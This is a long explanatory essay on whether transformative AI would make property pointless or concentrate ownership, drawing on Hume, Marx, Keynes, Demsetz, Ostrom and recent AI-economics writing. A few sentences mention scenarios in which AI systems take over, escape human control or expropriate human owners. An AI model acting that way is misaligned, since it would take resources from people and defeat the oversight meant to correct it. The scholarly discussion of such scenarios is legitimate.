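# Would transformative AI dissolve property institutions or entrench concentrated ownership?

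## What property is and what the dispute is about

Property is the set of social rules that settles who may use a thing, who may keep others away from it and who collects the income it yields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) points out that any society needs such rules to avoid constant quarrels over resources, though some societies have lasted for millennia without private ownership of land. In modern economies most people live mainly by selling their labour, and a smaller number live by owning things. Transformative AI, meaning AI, including robots, that can do nearly all economically valuable work without human labour, would take away the livelihood people get from selling their labour. Writers disagree sharply about what it would do to the livelihood people get from owning things.

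Such AI does not exist yet, and the term has been used more loosely. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky used it in 2016 for any AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use it for machines that, unaided, do every economically valuable task better than people. This labour-based meaning is more useful for a question about ownership, because the argument starts from what happens when most people no longer get their share of income through wages.

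### A bundle of rights

Lawyers usually treat ownership as a set of separate rights and duties rather than a single relation between a person and a thing. *Property in Land and Other Resources* (Cole and Ostrom, 2012) reproduces the jurist Tony Honoré's list of nine rights and two duties that make up full ownership of land. The argument about AI is mostly about the rights to use a resource, to exclude others from it, to draw income from it and to transfer it. A property right is a socially enforced claim to do any of these.

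Different people often hold the four rights to the same asset. A tenant can use a flat and keep strangers out but cannot sell the building. A shareholder in a chip company collects dividends and may sell the shares but may not run the machines in its factory. The economist Armen Alchian, writing for Econlib, an online economics library, says that in a corporation many people share the market value while managers decide how to use the assets. So a plan to give every citizen shares in AI companies would give them income without necessarily giving them any say over what the machines do.

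Some philosophers prefer to think of ownership as a single relation between a person and a thing rather than as a bundle of rights. Many who accept the bundle view consider the right to exclude the most important right in it. That seems correct for the economics, because an owner who cannot turn away people who don't pay will not draw much income.

The words "socially enforced" matter as much as the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who owns a steel factory and wants to close it. If her workers occupy the plant, she can have the police remove them without paying for the eviction. Private property lets individuals make decisions that the state enforces.

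### Ownership in law and ownership in fact

In 1981 about 1,800 families moved onto wasteland at the edge of Buenos Aires and divided it into small plots. They believed the state owned the land, but it was made up of thirteen privately owned tracts. The families stayed despite several attempts to evict them.

The owners had a legal right, which is what the law says a person owns, while the families had an economic right, which is what a person can actually use and keep. *Economic Property Rights* (Barzel and Allen 2023) defines an economic right as a person's ability, "in expected terms", to exercise a choice over a thing. The right comes in degrees, and it is weaker when a thief, an official or a flood is more likely to interfere. A squatter's hold is weaker than a legal owner's because the squatter can expect less help from the police and the courts.

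The Buenos Aires case gives a rough measure of what legal title adds to possession. In 1984 the provincial legislature expropriated the owners in order to give the plots to the occupants. Eight owners accepted compensation, and the families on their land received titles in 1989. Five others went to court for more money, and four of those cases were still open when Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010) reported their results in *Property Rights for the Poor*. The plots were almost identical and the families could not have known which owners would settle, so the two groups differed in little except legal title. The families with titles had 12% more constructed floor space, and their housing scored 37% higher on an index of quality. Their access to credit improved only modestly. The untitled families had kept their homes for more than twenty years, so possession alone was worth a good deal.

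Lawyers object to the economists' vocabulary. Cole and Grossman (2002), in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, argue that a right exists only where somebody else has an enforceable duty not to interfere. On this view, a thief who can eat, sell and guard the loot has a capability but no right. Geoffrey Hodgson, an economist, makes a similar complaint and prefers the older word "possession". They have a point about the word, but legal rights and actual control can still differ, and one of the main forecasts about AI is that they will differ greatly. In that forecast, the deeds to the data centres would still be valid in any courtroom, but nobody would be able to act on them.

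### Four property regimes

A property regime is the rule for who may use a resource. Cole and Ostrom set out the four that scholars conventionally distinguish. Each has a counterpart among the resources that go into AI, most of which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, surveys. (A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has a copy and suitable hardware can run it.)

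| Regime | Who may use the resource | Ordinary example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Anyone; nobody has a duty to stay out | A fishery without an owner | Weights that anyone may download |
| Common property | Members of a group, under the group's own rules | A village's alpine pasture | A data cooperative |
| Private property | The owner, and those whom the owner admits | A bicycle | A company's chip cluster |
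| State property | Those whom a public agency admits | A military base | A public supercomputer |

Real arrangements blur the lines. A corporation, with its thousands of co-owners, could pass for private or for common property.

People often miss the difference between open access and common property. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described an open-access pasture where each herder gains the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage, so that together the herders ruin the grass. He called this the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom's field studies of irrigation systems, fisheries and forests later showed that groups holding a resource as common property, with clear membership and their own rules, often avoid this outcome, some of them for centuries. Hardin's tragedy requires both a resource that use depletes and the lack of any rule about who may use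 it. The idea that abundance could make property pointless comes from the first condition, since nobody would need a rule if the grass were limitless.

### What makes ownership pay

A good is rival if one person's use takes it away from others. Land and chip time are rival. Released model weights are non-rival, because copying them takes nothing from the original holder. AI uses both kinds of good. Garrido-Merchán treats computing hardware and energy as plainly rival and the weights that run on them as non-rival.

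Exclusion cost is the cost of defining, monitoring and defending a claim to a resource. It is low for shoes and cars. For air it is so high that no one can enforce a private claim to a particular parcel, which is why, as Alchian notes, governments regulate pollution instead. Computing hardware has a low exclusion cost because it is easy to detect, meter and deny to people who have not paid.

Rent, in economics, is income from owning something whose supply cannot easily be increased. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, gives the example of a few people who own every oasis in a desert and live well by selling water. Then they all dig new oases until the desert is a swamp. They now have far more water to sell but earn less from all of it than they did before. Their deeds are still valid, which shows that ownership can stop producing income without anyone repealing it.

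The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. Trammell and Patel report that it has ranged from 20% to 40% in rich countries. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, it rises towards 100% after transformative AI arrives, because production no longer needs people and is limited instead by the supply of physical equipment such as chips and robots. When the share is 30%, a person who owns no capital can still earn part of the other 70% by working, but at 100% no income is left for workers.

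### Consumer goods and the assets that make them

Much of the disagreement about AI and property comes from using "property" to mean both ownership of consumer goods, such as bread and clothes, and ownership of the assets used to make them, such as chips, power plants and land.

If robots baked so cheaply that bakeries left loaves on the pavement for anyone who wanted one, nobody would bother to steal bread, and it would hardly matter who owned which loaf. But the ovens, the electricity supply and the wheat fields could all still have owners, who would decide whether there were loaves on the pavement the next day. An argument that property in bread would fade may be convincing, but it would take a separate argument to show that property in ovens would fade too.

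Houses complicate the distinction, since most people think of a house as their main asset. But Trammell and Patel observe that a cheap house plays no part in producing computers, robots or energy. It provides shelter, and in an automated economy it would behave more like a large, durable consumer good. Real estate makes up about half of all wealth for the poorer half of Americans. Today's statistics count a household with a $300,000 house and no shares as equally rich as a renting household with $300,000 in company stock, although only the renters have a claim on what the machines will produce.

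People who agree about nearly everything else disagree about whether unequal ownership matters when everyone has plenty. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, would gladly accept a world in which everyone has a thousand times more and other people own galaxies, provided that politics stayed stable. He reports that the economist Tom Holden thinks only inequality in consumption matters. Patel thinks extreme inequality of wealth is itself the problem. The best argument for concern about ownership, which Mowshowitz grants, is that enough wealth turns into power. Owners of productive assets can stop giving away what those assets produce, or attach conditions to it, which is a reason to care who owns them even when nobody is hungry.

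### Four possible outcomes

The forecasts come down to four outcomes.

1. Ownership fades because nobody needs it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, leans this way when he says that real abundance would shift our understanding of property rights considerably.
2. Ownership survives and concentrates. Trammell and Patel expect that, without heavy redistribution, approximately everything would eventually belong to the people who are richest when the transition comes, or to their heirs.
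3. Whoever commands the most force seizes the assets, whatever the deeds say. Mowshowitz considers it unwise to expect today's property rights to last indefinitely once AI far surpasses human abilities.
4. Ownership survives and policy spreads it. Growiec and colleagues favour giving every citizen income-earning assets, or taxing capital and paying out the proceeds.

These outcomes rest on separate premises. Property fades only if productive assets themselves stop being scarce. Concentration and spreading both depend on somebody still enforcing claims. Mowshowitz says Trammell and Patel leave this assumption unstated, along with the assumption that humans remain the main holders of capital. Spreading also requires a government strong enough to collect from the owners. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge this when they sketch an AI takeover and then set it aside because no tax policy would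 survive it. One outcome can also follow another. Trammell and Patel argue for a progressive global tax on capital because they predict concentration, and a government or an AI might one day seize a concentrated fortune.

Property can change owners, even drastically, without ceasing to exist. Alchian remarks that most critics of property rights want to move them from private hands to the government, but a government that decides how people use a resource holds a property right in it. Property would also survive under "fully automated luxury communism", an egalitarian extreme that Growiec and colleagues borrow from the writer Aaron Bastani, in which every citizen holds an equal stake in all physical capital. Access to data centres, for example, would still be restricted. A transfer of legal title may not show who gained, either. According to Alchian, in the last years of the Soviet Union the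 state still legally owned its enterprises, but their managers could open their own businesses while keeping their posts, and they siphoned the state's profits into them.

The new owner could also be an AI. In one scenario from Growiec and colleagues, AI systems build up their own capital beside the human economy and respect every human title, but the human-owned share of the total shrinks towards zero. They add that inequality among the people of a country is the same whether the missing income goes to foreigners or to machines. Even seizure need not abolish property, since Mowshowitz suggests that AIs might expropriate humans while respecting one another's claims. Property would fully dissolve only if chips, power plants and land became open access, so that no person, state or machine could exclude anyone from them.

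## The claim that abundance would make property pointless

The idea that plenty would make ownership pointless is much older than AI. In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume imagines a world where nature gives people everything they could want without work. The weather makes clothes unnecessary, and wild plants and springs provide the best food and drink. Hume thinks nobody there would have invented property. Anyone whose fruit was taken could pick another piece just as good, so a rule about who owned which fruit would be an "idle ceremonial".

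This picture rests on the general claim that property rules exist only because they are useful. Hume mentions two uses. The rules keep people from fighting over things, and they encourage people to make things, since few would plant a field if anyone could take the harvest. In the imagined garden, there is nothing to fight over and nobody needs to make anything. The argument about AI is stronger if it includes both uses, because machines that did all the work would not need to own anything to keep working.

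Hume also points to real cases of abundance. People leave air and water in common, although nobody can live without them, and they treat land the same way in fertile countries with few inhabitants. Those who defended free use of the seas always argued that ships do not use the sea up, and Hume remarks that nobody would have claimed an ocean if the gains from navigation were also inexhaustible. In some places, people may own water but not land, because they have more land than they can use and very little water.

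The dry country is better evidence than air. Air is plentiful, but it is also very hard to keep people from using it, so the example doesn't show which of the two facts keeps it unowned. In the dry country, people who can defend a well can usually defend the field beside it, but they bother only with the well. This suggests that ownership depends on how scarce each resource is, so a society could have more consumer goods than it could use and still fight over electricity.

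Hume's abundance also comes straight from nature and requires no equipment to produce, so nobody can withhold it.

### Generosity as a second route

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, traces property to the combination of limited human generosity and the scarcity of goods compared with what people want. A large enough increase in "the benevolence of men, or the bounty of nature" would therefore make the rules of property useless. His examples of generosity are friends, who share things freely, and married couples, who stop distinguishing mine from yours.

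In *Of Justice* he adds that new religious movements often tried to hold their goods in common, but went back to separate property once their members' selfishness returned. So his good evidence for generosity comes from households and friendships, since the larger experiments he knew of failed.

The argument is stronger when it combines abundance with generosity. If a meal costs the owner of a robot kitchen a hundredth of a cent, feeding a stranger takes very little kindness, even though the meal isn't free. But Hume's married couple share the house as well as the dinner, while the generous owner would share the meals and keep the kitchen.

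Hume measures scarcity against wants, so his condition for property becoming pointless is harder to meet than it looks. A thousandfold rise in output would still leave goods scarce if wants rose as fast. In the same section he calls the desire to acquire possessions "insatiable, perpetual, universal". This is consistent with his claim that abundance would make property pointless, because he treats the land of plenty as a fiction that shows what property is for. Anyone who treats it as a forecast has to explain why wants would stop growing.

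### Marx and Keynes

Marx put abundance at the end of a long process in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 comments on a programme for the German workers' party. In the first phase of communism he describes, the means of production already belong to everyone in common, but people still get goods in proportion to their work. Each worker receives a certificate for the hours worked, less a deduction for common funds, and exchanges it for goods that took as many hours to make. Marx thinks this is still unfair, because it applies one standard to people who differ in strength and in how many children they have to feed. Society can hand out goods according to need only in a "higher phase", when people want to work for its own sake and wealth flows more abundantly.

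In Marx, private ownership of the factories ends first, and plenty later ends the rationing of consumer goods. He insists on this order because he thinks the way a society distributes consumer goods depends on who owns the means of production. On that view, anyone who expects free goods from robots owned by a few people has the order backwards. Transformative AI would remove one of his conditions for ending rationing, though, because people would not have to learn to love work if machines did it.

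In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He thought the struggle for subsistence might be over by then, or nearly so, if there were no important wars and no important growth in population.

Keynes acknowledged that human needs may seem insatiable, but he divided them into two kinds. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and he thought these could be satisfied, perhaps quite soon. People feel relative needs only because satisfying them puts them above others. These may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living.

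Keynes mentions property almost in passing. He wrote that societies keep customs about the distribution of wealth that they know to be distasteful and unjust because those customs help capital to accumulate. Once accumulation no longer matters much, people will be free to discard them. This claim is weaker than Hume's, which is that people living in abundance would never have invented property. Keynes describes people who have inherited property and may now abolish it. They might not, particularly if those who benefit from the old customs have a say.

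Keynes suggested that by 2030 a fifteen-hour week might be enough work for most people. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, observes that productivity has soared but leisure has not. This is some evidence against the idea that people stop wanting more once they are comfortable, but it isn't decisive, because most people live on wages and few employers offer a fifteen-hour week.

### Elon Musk on money

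Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has done the most to publicise the modern version. In an interview with the investor Nikhil Kamath on 30 November 2025 (transcribed by Singju Post, 2025), he predicted that work would become optional and that everyone would have a "universal high income". Royle quotes him arguing in the same conversation that people use money as a "database for labor allocation", and that once AI and robots can satisfy all human needs, "money disappears as a concept".

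Musk has repeated the prediction through 2026 with varying confidence:

- In January he told people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "It won't matter". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, adds that Musk expects everyone to have an income that buys whatever they want.
- In June, as SpaceX's stock market listing made him the first trillionaire, he said that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future", as Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, reports.
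- In July he gave *The Economist* a date, 2036. People want money only to buy goods and services, he argued, and robots will produce more of both than anyone could consume. The account is in Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*.
- In September he told China Media Group that it was "not clear" to him that money would matter, and that robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*, notes that he has made similar predictions for years and kept pushing back the date.

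OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks money will still matter in ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). The investor Vinod Khosla accepts the technical forecast but says money will stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg interprets Khosla as saying that producing abundance does not solve the problem of distributing it.

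Musk's statements are all about money, which is only one of the things people own. Business Chief, in *Elon Musk*, quotes his illustration that a trillion dollars is useless on a desert island because there is no labour there to allocate. He is right about the dollars, but owning the only fishing boat would still help a castaway, and more so if a second castaway arrived. Musk told his June interviewer that his trillion "represents some percentage ownership in companies". If dollars became useless, that ownership would still determine who directs the robots, as long as somebody enforced it.

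The advice about retirement has the same problem. A worker whose pension fund holds shares owns a small part of the companies that would run the machines, and anyone who believes Trammell and Patel's forecast should want more of those shares. Musk also expects prices to fall, which would make each saved dollar buy more. Savings would become useless only if people could get everything they wanted without buying it, which would require someone to give it to them.

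In the Kamath interview, as transcribed in Gigafact's *Elon Musk*, Musk called energy "the true currency" and pointed out that nobody can create it by passing a law. People wouldn't accept something as payment if everyone could have unlimited amounts of it. So Musk grants that at least one input to his economy stays scarce, and whatever stays scarce is worth owning. This report discusses later how scarce energy would be. Even so, the world he describes resembles Hume's dry country more than Hume's garden, with power stations in place of wells.

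### Ben Thompson's reply to forecasts of extreme inequality

Ben Thompson makes a more careful case in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, which answers Trammell and Patel. He begins with the abundance argument that if AI can do every job, robots can do every job for everyone, so everyone can have everything. He asks whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire is already met.

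Thompson infers what people will get from what robots can do. That conclusion follows only if the robots' inputs are nearly free or their owners are willing to share.

His second point, which has little to do with abundance, is that it seems odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still under human control and still subject to the property law of 2025. A future in which humans lose control of AI seems more realistic to him. He doesn't say how he expects the understanding of property rights to shift, and he doesn't claim that property would disappear.

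The rest of the essay is about work. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81% in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later, yet people found new jobs that paid far more. Thompson expects this to happen again because "humans want humans". He predicts that people will prefer human lovers, human podcasters and art made by humans, and that perfect goods any robot can make won't impress a partner. He also grants that people judge their lives by comparison with others, and says social media made people feel poorer by showing them private jets and beaches.

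This supports his argument about inequality and weakens the argument that property would become pointless. If people still compete for partners, status and handmade things, then some of the goods they care about most will stay scarce however capable robots become. People will trade for those goods, so they will want something to trade with. Thompson mentions in a footnote that he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art and working hard to build up capital for her.

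### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument. The version below combines their best points and lists the later sections that bear on each premise.

1. People keep property rules because the rules prevent conflict over scarce things and reward production, and they drop rules that no longer do either. The section on when it pays to define and enforce ownership tests this in theory. The section on resources that became scarce or cheap tests it against history.
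2. Machines do nearly all the work, so finished goods and services cost almost nothing. Labour is only one cost of making things, so the sections on scarce inputs test this premise too.
3. The inputs become plentiful as well. Musk gives the best reason to expect this when he imagines robots that mine raw materials, make chips and build solar panels, and so produce nearly everything that they themselves need. The section on compute and energy tests whether such a loop could run without limit, and the section on land and raw materials deals with what no robot can manufacture.
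4. People can satisfy their wants without having more than others. Keynes doubted this for one whole class of needs. The section on land and other goods in fixed supply looks at positional goods, which people value because few can have them.
5. Whoever controls the machines lets everyone have what they produce. If inputs really were plentiful, anyone could build machines and this premise would hardly matter. Otherwise it depends on generosity, law or force, and the sections on concentration, on whether the strongest party would respect ownership, on political power and on public funds all bear on it.
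6. Therefore nobody would gain by excluding anyone from anything, and property would fall out of use.

The conclusion that property would disappear depends on every premise. The milder forecast, that only consumer goods would stop being worth owning, does not require chips, power and land to become plentiful. It is close to what Thompson's first point supports and is much easier to believe.

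## When it pays to define and enforce ownership

In Hume's dry country, people defend the well and leave the field beside it alone. Scarcity explains part of that choice, but guarding also takes time and money, so a thing can be scarce and still not be worth guarding. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1967) explained when ownership appears by comparing what it gains people with the time and money it takes. Most later writers on the question either extend his theory or argue with it.

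Demsetz starts with externalities, effects on other people that decision-makers ignore because taking them into account would cost too much. A hunter who kills the last breeding beavers in a valley imposes a loss on every later hunter but has no reason to consider it. An owner of the valley would consider it, because next year's beavers would also be theirs. Demsetz argues that people create property rights once the gain from taking these effects into account exceeds the cost, usually because of new technology or new markets. He doesn't assume that anyone plans the change, since customs and court rulings may shift by trial and error. He also accepts that some communities prefer state ownership to private ownership.

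Ownership also makes bargaining easier. Suppose anyone may use a piece of land, and a farmer offers to pay an engineer not to dam the stream. Even if the engineer agrees, someone else could build the dam, so the farmer has to make a deal with everyone. If the engineer owned the site, one agreement would be enough. Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, regards this point as Demsetz's distinctive contribution, because Hobbes, Locke and Blackstone had already made much of the rest of the argument.

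Demsetz illustrates how enforcement costs affect ownership. Wandering peoples usually treat weapons and pots as private property because a family can guard them while it goes about its day. Some farming peoples own their crops but not their land, because they have to abandon a field for several years after the harvest while the soil recovers, and guarding it during that time would take more effort than it was worth.

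### The Labrador fur trade

Demsetz's main evidence comes from the Montagnais (now usually called the Innu), who lived in the forests around Quebec and on the Labrador Peninsula. He relied mostly on a 1954 study by the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock.

Before the fur trade, people hunted for food and for the few furs their families needed. Each kill left less game for others, but the loss was too small to be worth preventing. Leacock found no sign of private hunting land in the missionary Paul Le Jeune's account of his winter with the Montagnais in 1633–34, or in another account from 1647–48.

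European traders then made furs much more valuable, so people hunted far more, and the loss each hunter imposed on the others grew. By the early eighteenth century, groups around Quebec were taking plots about two leagues square for exclusive hunting, at first only temporarily. An account from 1723 describes hunters marking their grounds by cutting their crests into trees, and by mid-century the territories were fairly stable. Some families divided their land into quarters, hunted a different quarter each year, and kept a reserve in the middle for bad years. Saving game this way made sense only because they could keep others out.

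Demsetz contrasts this with the south-western plains, where no such territories developed. Until Europeans brought cattle, no plains animal was as commercially valuable as the beaver, so owning hunting land offered little gain. Plains animals also graze over wide tracts, while forest animals keep to small areas, so an owner on the plains would have had to stop the herd from walking onto the next parcel. In the Northwest, where forest animals were most common and trading schooners often stopped, families had hunting rights that their children could inherit.

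### How well the case holds up

Historians have challenged the dates, since the territories may be older than the trade that supposedly created them. *Foreword* (Morantz, 2018), a history of the dispute, reports that scholars now agree the system is "old", and Feit (2004) argues that it could have existed before Europeans arrived. *Native hunting districts* (2014) summarises a study by Michel Morin, who concludes that the French had no difficulty recognising the territories of Indigenous nations at the start of the seventeenth century. New France also had well-defined hunting districts under the heads of family bands, where outsiders needed permission to hunt. Morin thinks this arrangement was probably Indigenous in origin.

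It is also doubtful that the territories were private property. *Common Property Resources and Hunting Territories* (Berkes 1986) describes a similar system among the Cree of Chisasibi on James Bay. A "beaver boss" decides who may trap on a stretch of land, sets the quota, and opens and closes the season. He acts as a steward for the community and can lose the position if he abuses it. Nobody may stop a person from taking what a family needs to survive. Leacock recorded a related rule among the Montagnais, who let a hungry traveller kill another family's beavers for food but not to sell the fur. Krier says Demsetz misread this evidence when he wrote of retaliation against trespass, though Demsetz quotes a version of the rule. Exclusive rights therefore covered only the commercial fur, and the food was common.

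The territories also did not reliably protect the beaver. Krier cites historians who found that beaver numbers fell sharply after the trade arrived. Carlos and Lewis (1999), in *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade*, compared three posts of the Hudson's Bay Company, the English fur-trading firm. At Fort Churchill, where the company was the only buyer, hunters received little of the rise in European prices, and the beaver stock held up. At Fort Albany and York Factory, French traders competed for furs, prices at the posts rose, and hunters depleted the beaver. On Demsetz's theory, the higher prices should have strengthened the case for ownership, but they also gave everyone more reason to trap quickly.

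Demsetz's comparison between kinds of animal has held up better. Berkes adds that territories form only when a resource is neither superabundant nor very scarce. The Cree at Chisasibi have territories for beaver and geese, but not for fish and small game, which are always available, or for moose and black bear, which are too rare there to be worth the trouble. Caribou are valuable but wander unpredictably. At Whapmagoostui, further north, government records still list traplines, but beavers are so few that nobody runs working territories.

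The goose hunt is also evidence about the difficulty of enforcing ownership. Chisasibi's coast is deeply indented and its geese gather in patches, so a boss can control a hunting spot. At Waskaganish, where every hunter can easily reach the bay, there are no goose territories, although the Hudson's Bay Company traded at both places. This supports Demsetz's reasoning better than the Montagnais sequence does, since the same people trading with the same company claimed one resource and left another open.

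### Who changes the rules

Demsetz explains why people might want ownership but not how they get it. Wyman (2005), in *From Fur to Fish*, objects that Demsetz assumes demand for property rights will create its own supply. Banner (2002), in *Transitions between Property Regimes*, adds that changing property regimes is likely to be costly. Krier considers this the fatal difficulty, because people who could not cooperate to limit hunting would have to cooperate to divide up the land.

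Krier's partial answer goes back to Hume's *Treatise*. Without a meeting or a government, people may start leaving one another's possessions alone because each sees that doing so benefits them as long as others do the same. But Krier suggests that such a convention comes under threat as resources become more valuable, which is the opposite of what Demsetz expected. Fitzpatrick (2006) also questions the story of steady success, and discusses communities that lose the ability to exclude outsiders and countries where competing legal authorities leave exclusion incomplete.

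Something similar happened to the James Bay Cree in the early 1920s, when fur prices boomed and outside trappers moved in. A Hudson's Bay Company manager called it a "free for all" in which trappers almost exterminated the beaver. Recovery began when a trader and the hunters at Waskaganish set up a beaver sanctuary between 1929 and 1932, with a ten-year ban on trapping. Governments later extended the scheme.

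Rising value doesn't determine which kind of ownership people will choose, either. Krier restates Demsetz's test as a choice among several regimes. People discard any regime they expect to cost more to set up than it would return, then choose the one with the largest net benefit. The result could be private ownership, common ownership with tighter rules, or no change.

In an essay for Econlib, Rosolino Candela points out that Demsetz also assumes the hunters would not fight over the furs. A later section discusses force as a basis for ownership.

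### The test, and what AI does to it

Despite these problems, the comparison of gain and cost is useful, and it is easy to write down. Let G be the loss that excluding people avoids, and let C be the exclusion cost. Ownership pays when

**G > C**

Both amounts have to cover the same people and the same period, for example by measuring each in dollars per person per year. "Ownership" here means any system that keeps somebody out, including common ownership by a closed group.

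G has two parts, matching Hume's two uses for property: the waste and conflict that arise when anyone can use a resource, and the output lost because people have little reason to produce it. Demsetz applies the second part to patents and copyright. A new idea can't be overused the way a pasture can, but he thinks fewer people would work on new ideas if everyone could copy them immediately.

Transformative AI would lower both G and C. Abundance would lower G, because unrestricted use does less harm when there is more to go round. But cheap sensors, drones and automatic record keeping would lower C. A drone could count the cattle on a shared range, a sensor could log every litre drawn from a well, and software could keep the accounts and send the bills.

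Suppose that careless sharing of a water supply wastes $5 a year per user and metering costs $20 a year per user. Metering would cost more than it saves, so the supply stays common. If AI then makes water more plentiful, which cuts the waste to $1, and also cuts the cost of metering to 10 cents, metering saves a net 90 cents per user. Ownership becomes worth enforcing even though water is less scarce.

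The same reasoning gives a general rule. If plenty divides G by *a* and cheaper enforcement divides C by *b*, ownership pays after the change when

**G/C > a/b**

In the water example, G/C is 1/4 and *a/b* is 5/200, or 1/40. G/C is larger, so ownership passes the test. For something that people already own, G/C is above 1, so ownership fades only if scarcity falls enough faster than exclusion cost that *a/b* exceeds G/C. Suppose an owner spends $10 on exclusion to avoid $50 of losses. If the losses fall a hundredfold and the cost falls tenfold, the owner would be spending $1 to avoid 50 cents of losses, and ownership no longer pays. If both fall a hundredfold, the owner spends 10 cents to avoid 50 cents of losses, the same ratio as before.

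In Hume's garden G is exactly zero, so even the smallest exclusion cost would exceed it. This is the only case in which falling exclusion costs make no difference. In Elon Musk's economy energy stays scarce, so G stays above zero for energy and for whatever needs a lot of it.

Three complications make ownership harder to dislodge than the simple test suggests.

Setting up a system of ownership usually costs more than running it. Suppose a register and its meters cost $20 per person to install, last ten years and cost 50 cents per person a year to maintain. Ignoring interest, that comes to $2.50 a year, so a community would install them only if they prevented at least that much waste. Once the system is in place, people would keep it until the waste it prevents falls below 50 cents a year. An existing property system can therefore last even when goods become so plentiful that nobody would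 set one up.

Abundance also lowers C, even without sensors. Someone who can get bread for free won't bother to steal it. Beaver poaching became more tempting when fur prices rose, and it should become less tempting when they fall. Claims to very cheap goods might therefore last because nobody challenges them.

G measures the gain to everyone, while a person who fences off a resource usually cares about their own income. Suppose each water user would pay up to $30 a year for access. Before AI, a claimant who fenced off the supply and charged $25 would clear $5 per user after paying $20 for metering, even though the metering prevented only $5 of waste. After AI, with metering at $0.10, the claimant would clear $24.90 while preventing $1 of waste. If water were truly plentiful, users would avoid the charge by finding it elsewhere. Otherwise, low-cost exclusion makes it profitable to enclose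 things that would be better left open. Demsetz's theory describes what would benefit the group, so it is a poor guide to what a single strong claimant would do.

### Barzel on rights with gaps

The economist Yoram Barzel thought that ownership is always partial, because a thing has many valuable features and measuring all of them costs too much. Demsetz, by contrast, often writes as if people either own a thing or don't. In *Economic Analysis of Property Rights*, Barzel and Allen criticize the standard market model for assuming that every good has a complete and perfect owner. In practice, people also get goods by waiting in line at restaurants, cinemas and grocery stores, so price alone doesn't determine who gets them.

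Barzel used the term "public domain" for the part of an asset that its owner leaves unclaimed. A restaurant charges for dinner but not for salt, since billing customers by the pinch would cost more than the salt. Some customers take more than they need, and the restaurant puts up with it. The restaurant still controls the door, the tables and the kitchen, so customers have free use of one feature of a place someone else owns.

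Barzel's *Economic Property Rights* refines Demsetz's account. It also holds that people choose the arrangement that leaves them with the most wealth after the costs of establishing and keeping their rights, but it applies this test to each feature of an asset separately. If features were cheap to measure, owners could claim some that they now leave alone. The owner of a chip cluster might charge separately for memory, for priority at busy hours and for power drawn during a heatwave, instead of charging one price for everything.

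### Libecap on who gains

The economist Gary Libecap asked why communities so often fail to adopt property rules that would make them richer overall. In Wyman's account, Libecap sees property rights as political institutions that emerge from contracting, by which he means both private negotiation and lobbying officials. People agree to a new rule only if they expect it to leave them no worse off, so how the rule divides the gains matters as much as their size.

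Suppose ten people fish a lake and earn $100 in total. The best fisher earns $30 and the other nine earn $70 together. Fixed quotas would let the fish recover and raise the total to $150. If everyone gets an equal quota worth $15, the nine gain $65 together, but the best fisher's income falls from $30 to $15, so that person has good reason to block the plan. The others could offer $15 in compensation and still be $50 better off, but first they would all have to agree on what the best fisher used to earn, and the best fisher would have a reason to exaggerate.

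Wyman agrees that distribution matters but thinks Libecap treats politics too much like a market. Buyers and sellers must consent to a trade, but a legislature can change property rights without the consent of everyone affected. The outcome therefore depends partly on which groups have influence and how many officials can veto the change. Wyman studied American coastal fisheries, where economists had recommended tradable quotas for decades but regulators had adopted few.

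This is the most serious objection to using G > C as a forecast. Ownership of a newly valuable resource may be established late even when it would help nearly everyone, or early and in a badly designed form if that helps the people whose consent is needed. For AI, the bargaining would include companies that already hold the chips and governments that control land and power connections. People who had lost their wages could no longer use strikes to apply pressure, which a later section considers.

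### Ostrom on lasting common ownership

Demsetz thought communal ownership brought heavy waste, because users ignore the costs they impose on others and cannot easily agree to stop. Elinor Ostrom's long-lived commons were exceptions. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight conditions that they tended to share:

1. The resource has clear boundaries, and everyone knows who may use it.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and members' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
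3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
6. Members have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government does not challenge the group's right to make its own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups, each with responsibilities of its own.

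The Chisasibi goose hunt meets several of these conditions. A boss controls access to each area, rotates the hunting spots so that the geese can feed, and stops people from shooting into large flocks. The boss could not patrol the whole area alone, so the system depends on the community's support. That support weakened in the years before the James Bay Agreement of 1975, which some hunters read as giving everyone individual freedom to hunt. Within a few years hunters found that uncontrolled shooting meant fewer geese for everyone, and they revived the bosses' authority, solving as a group a problem that Demsetz expected private owners to solve. By then a camp might have forty to sixty hunters, up from about ten.

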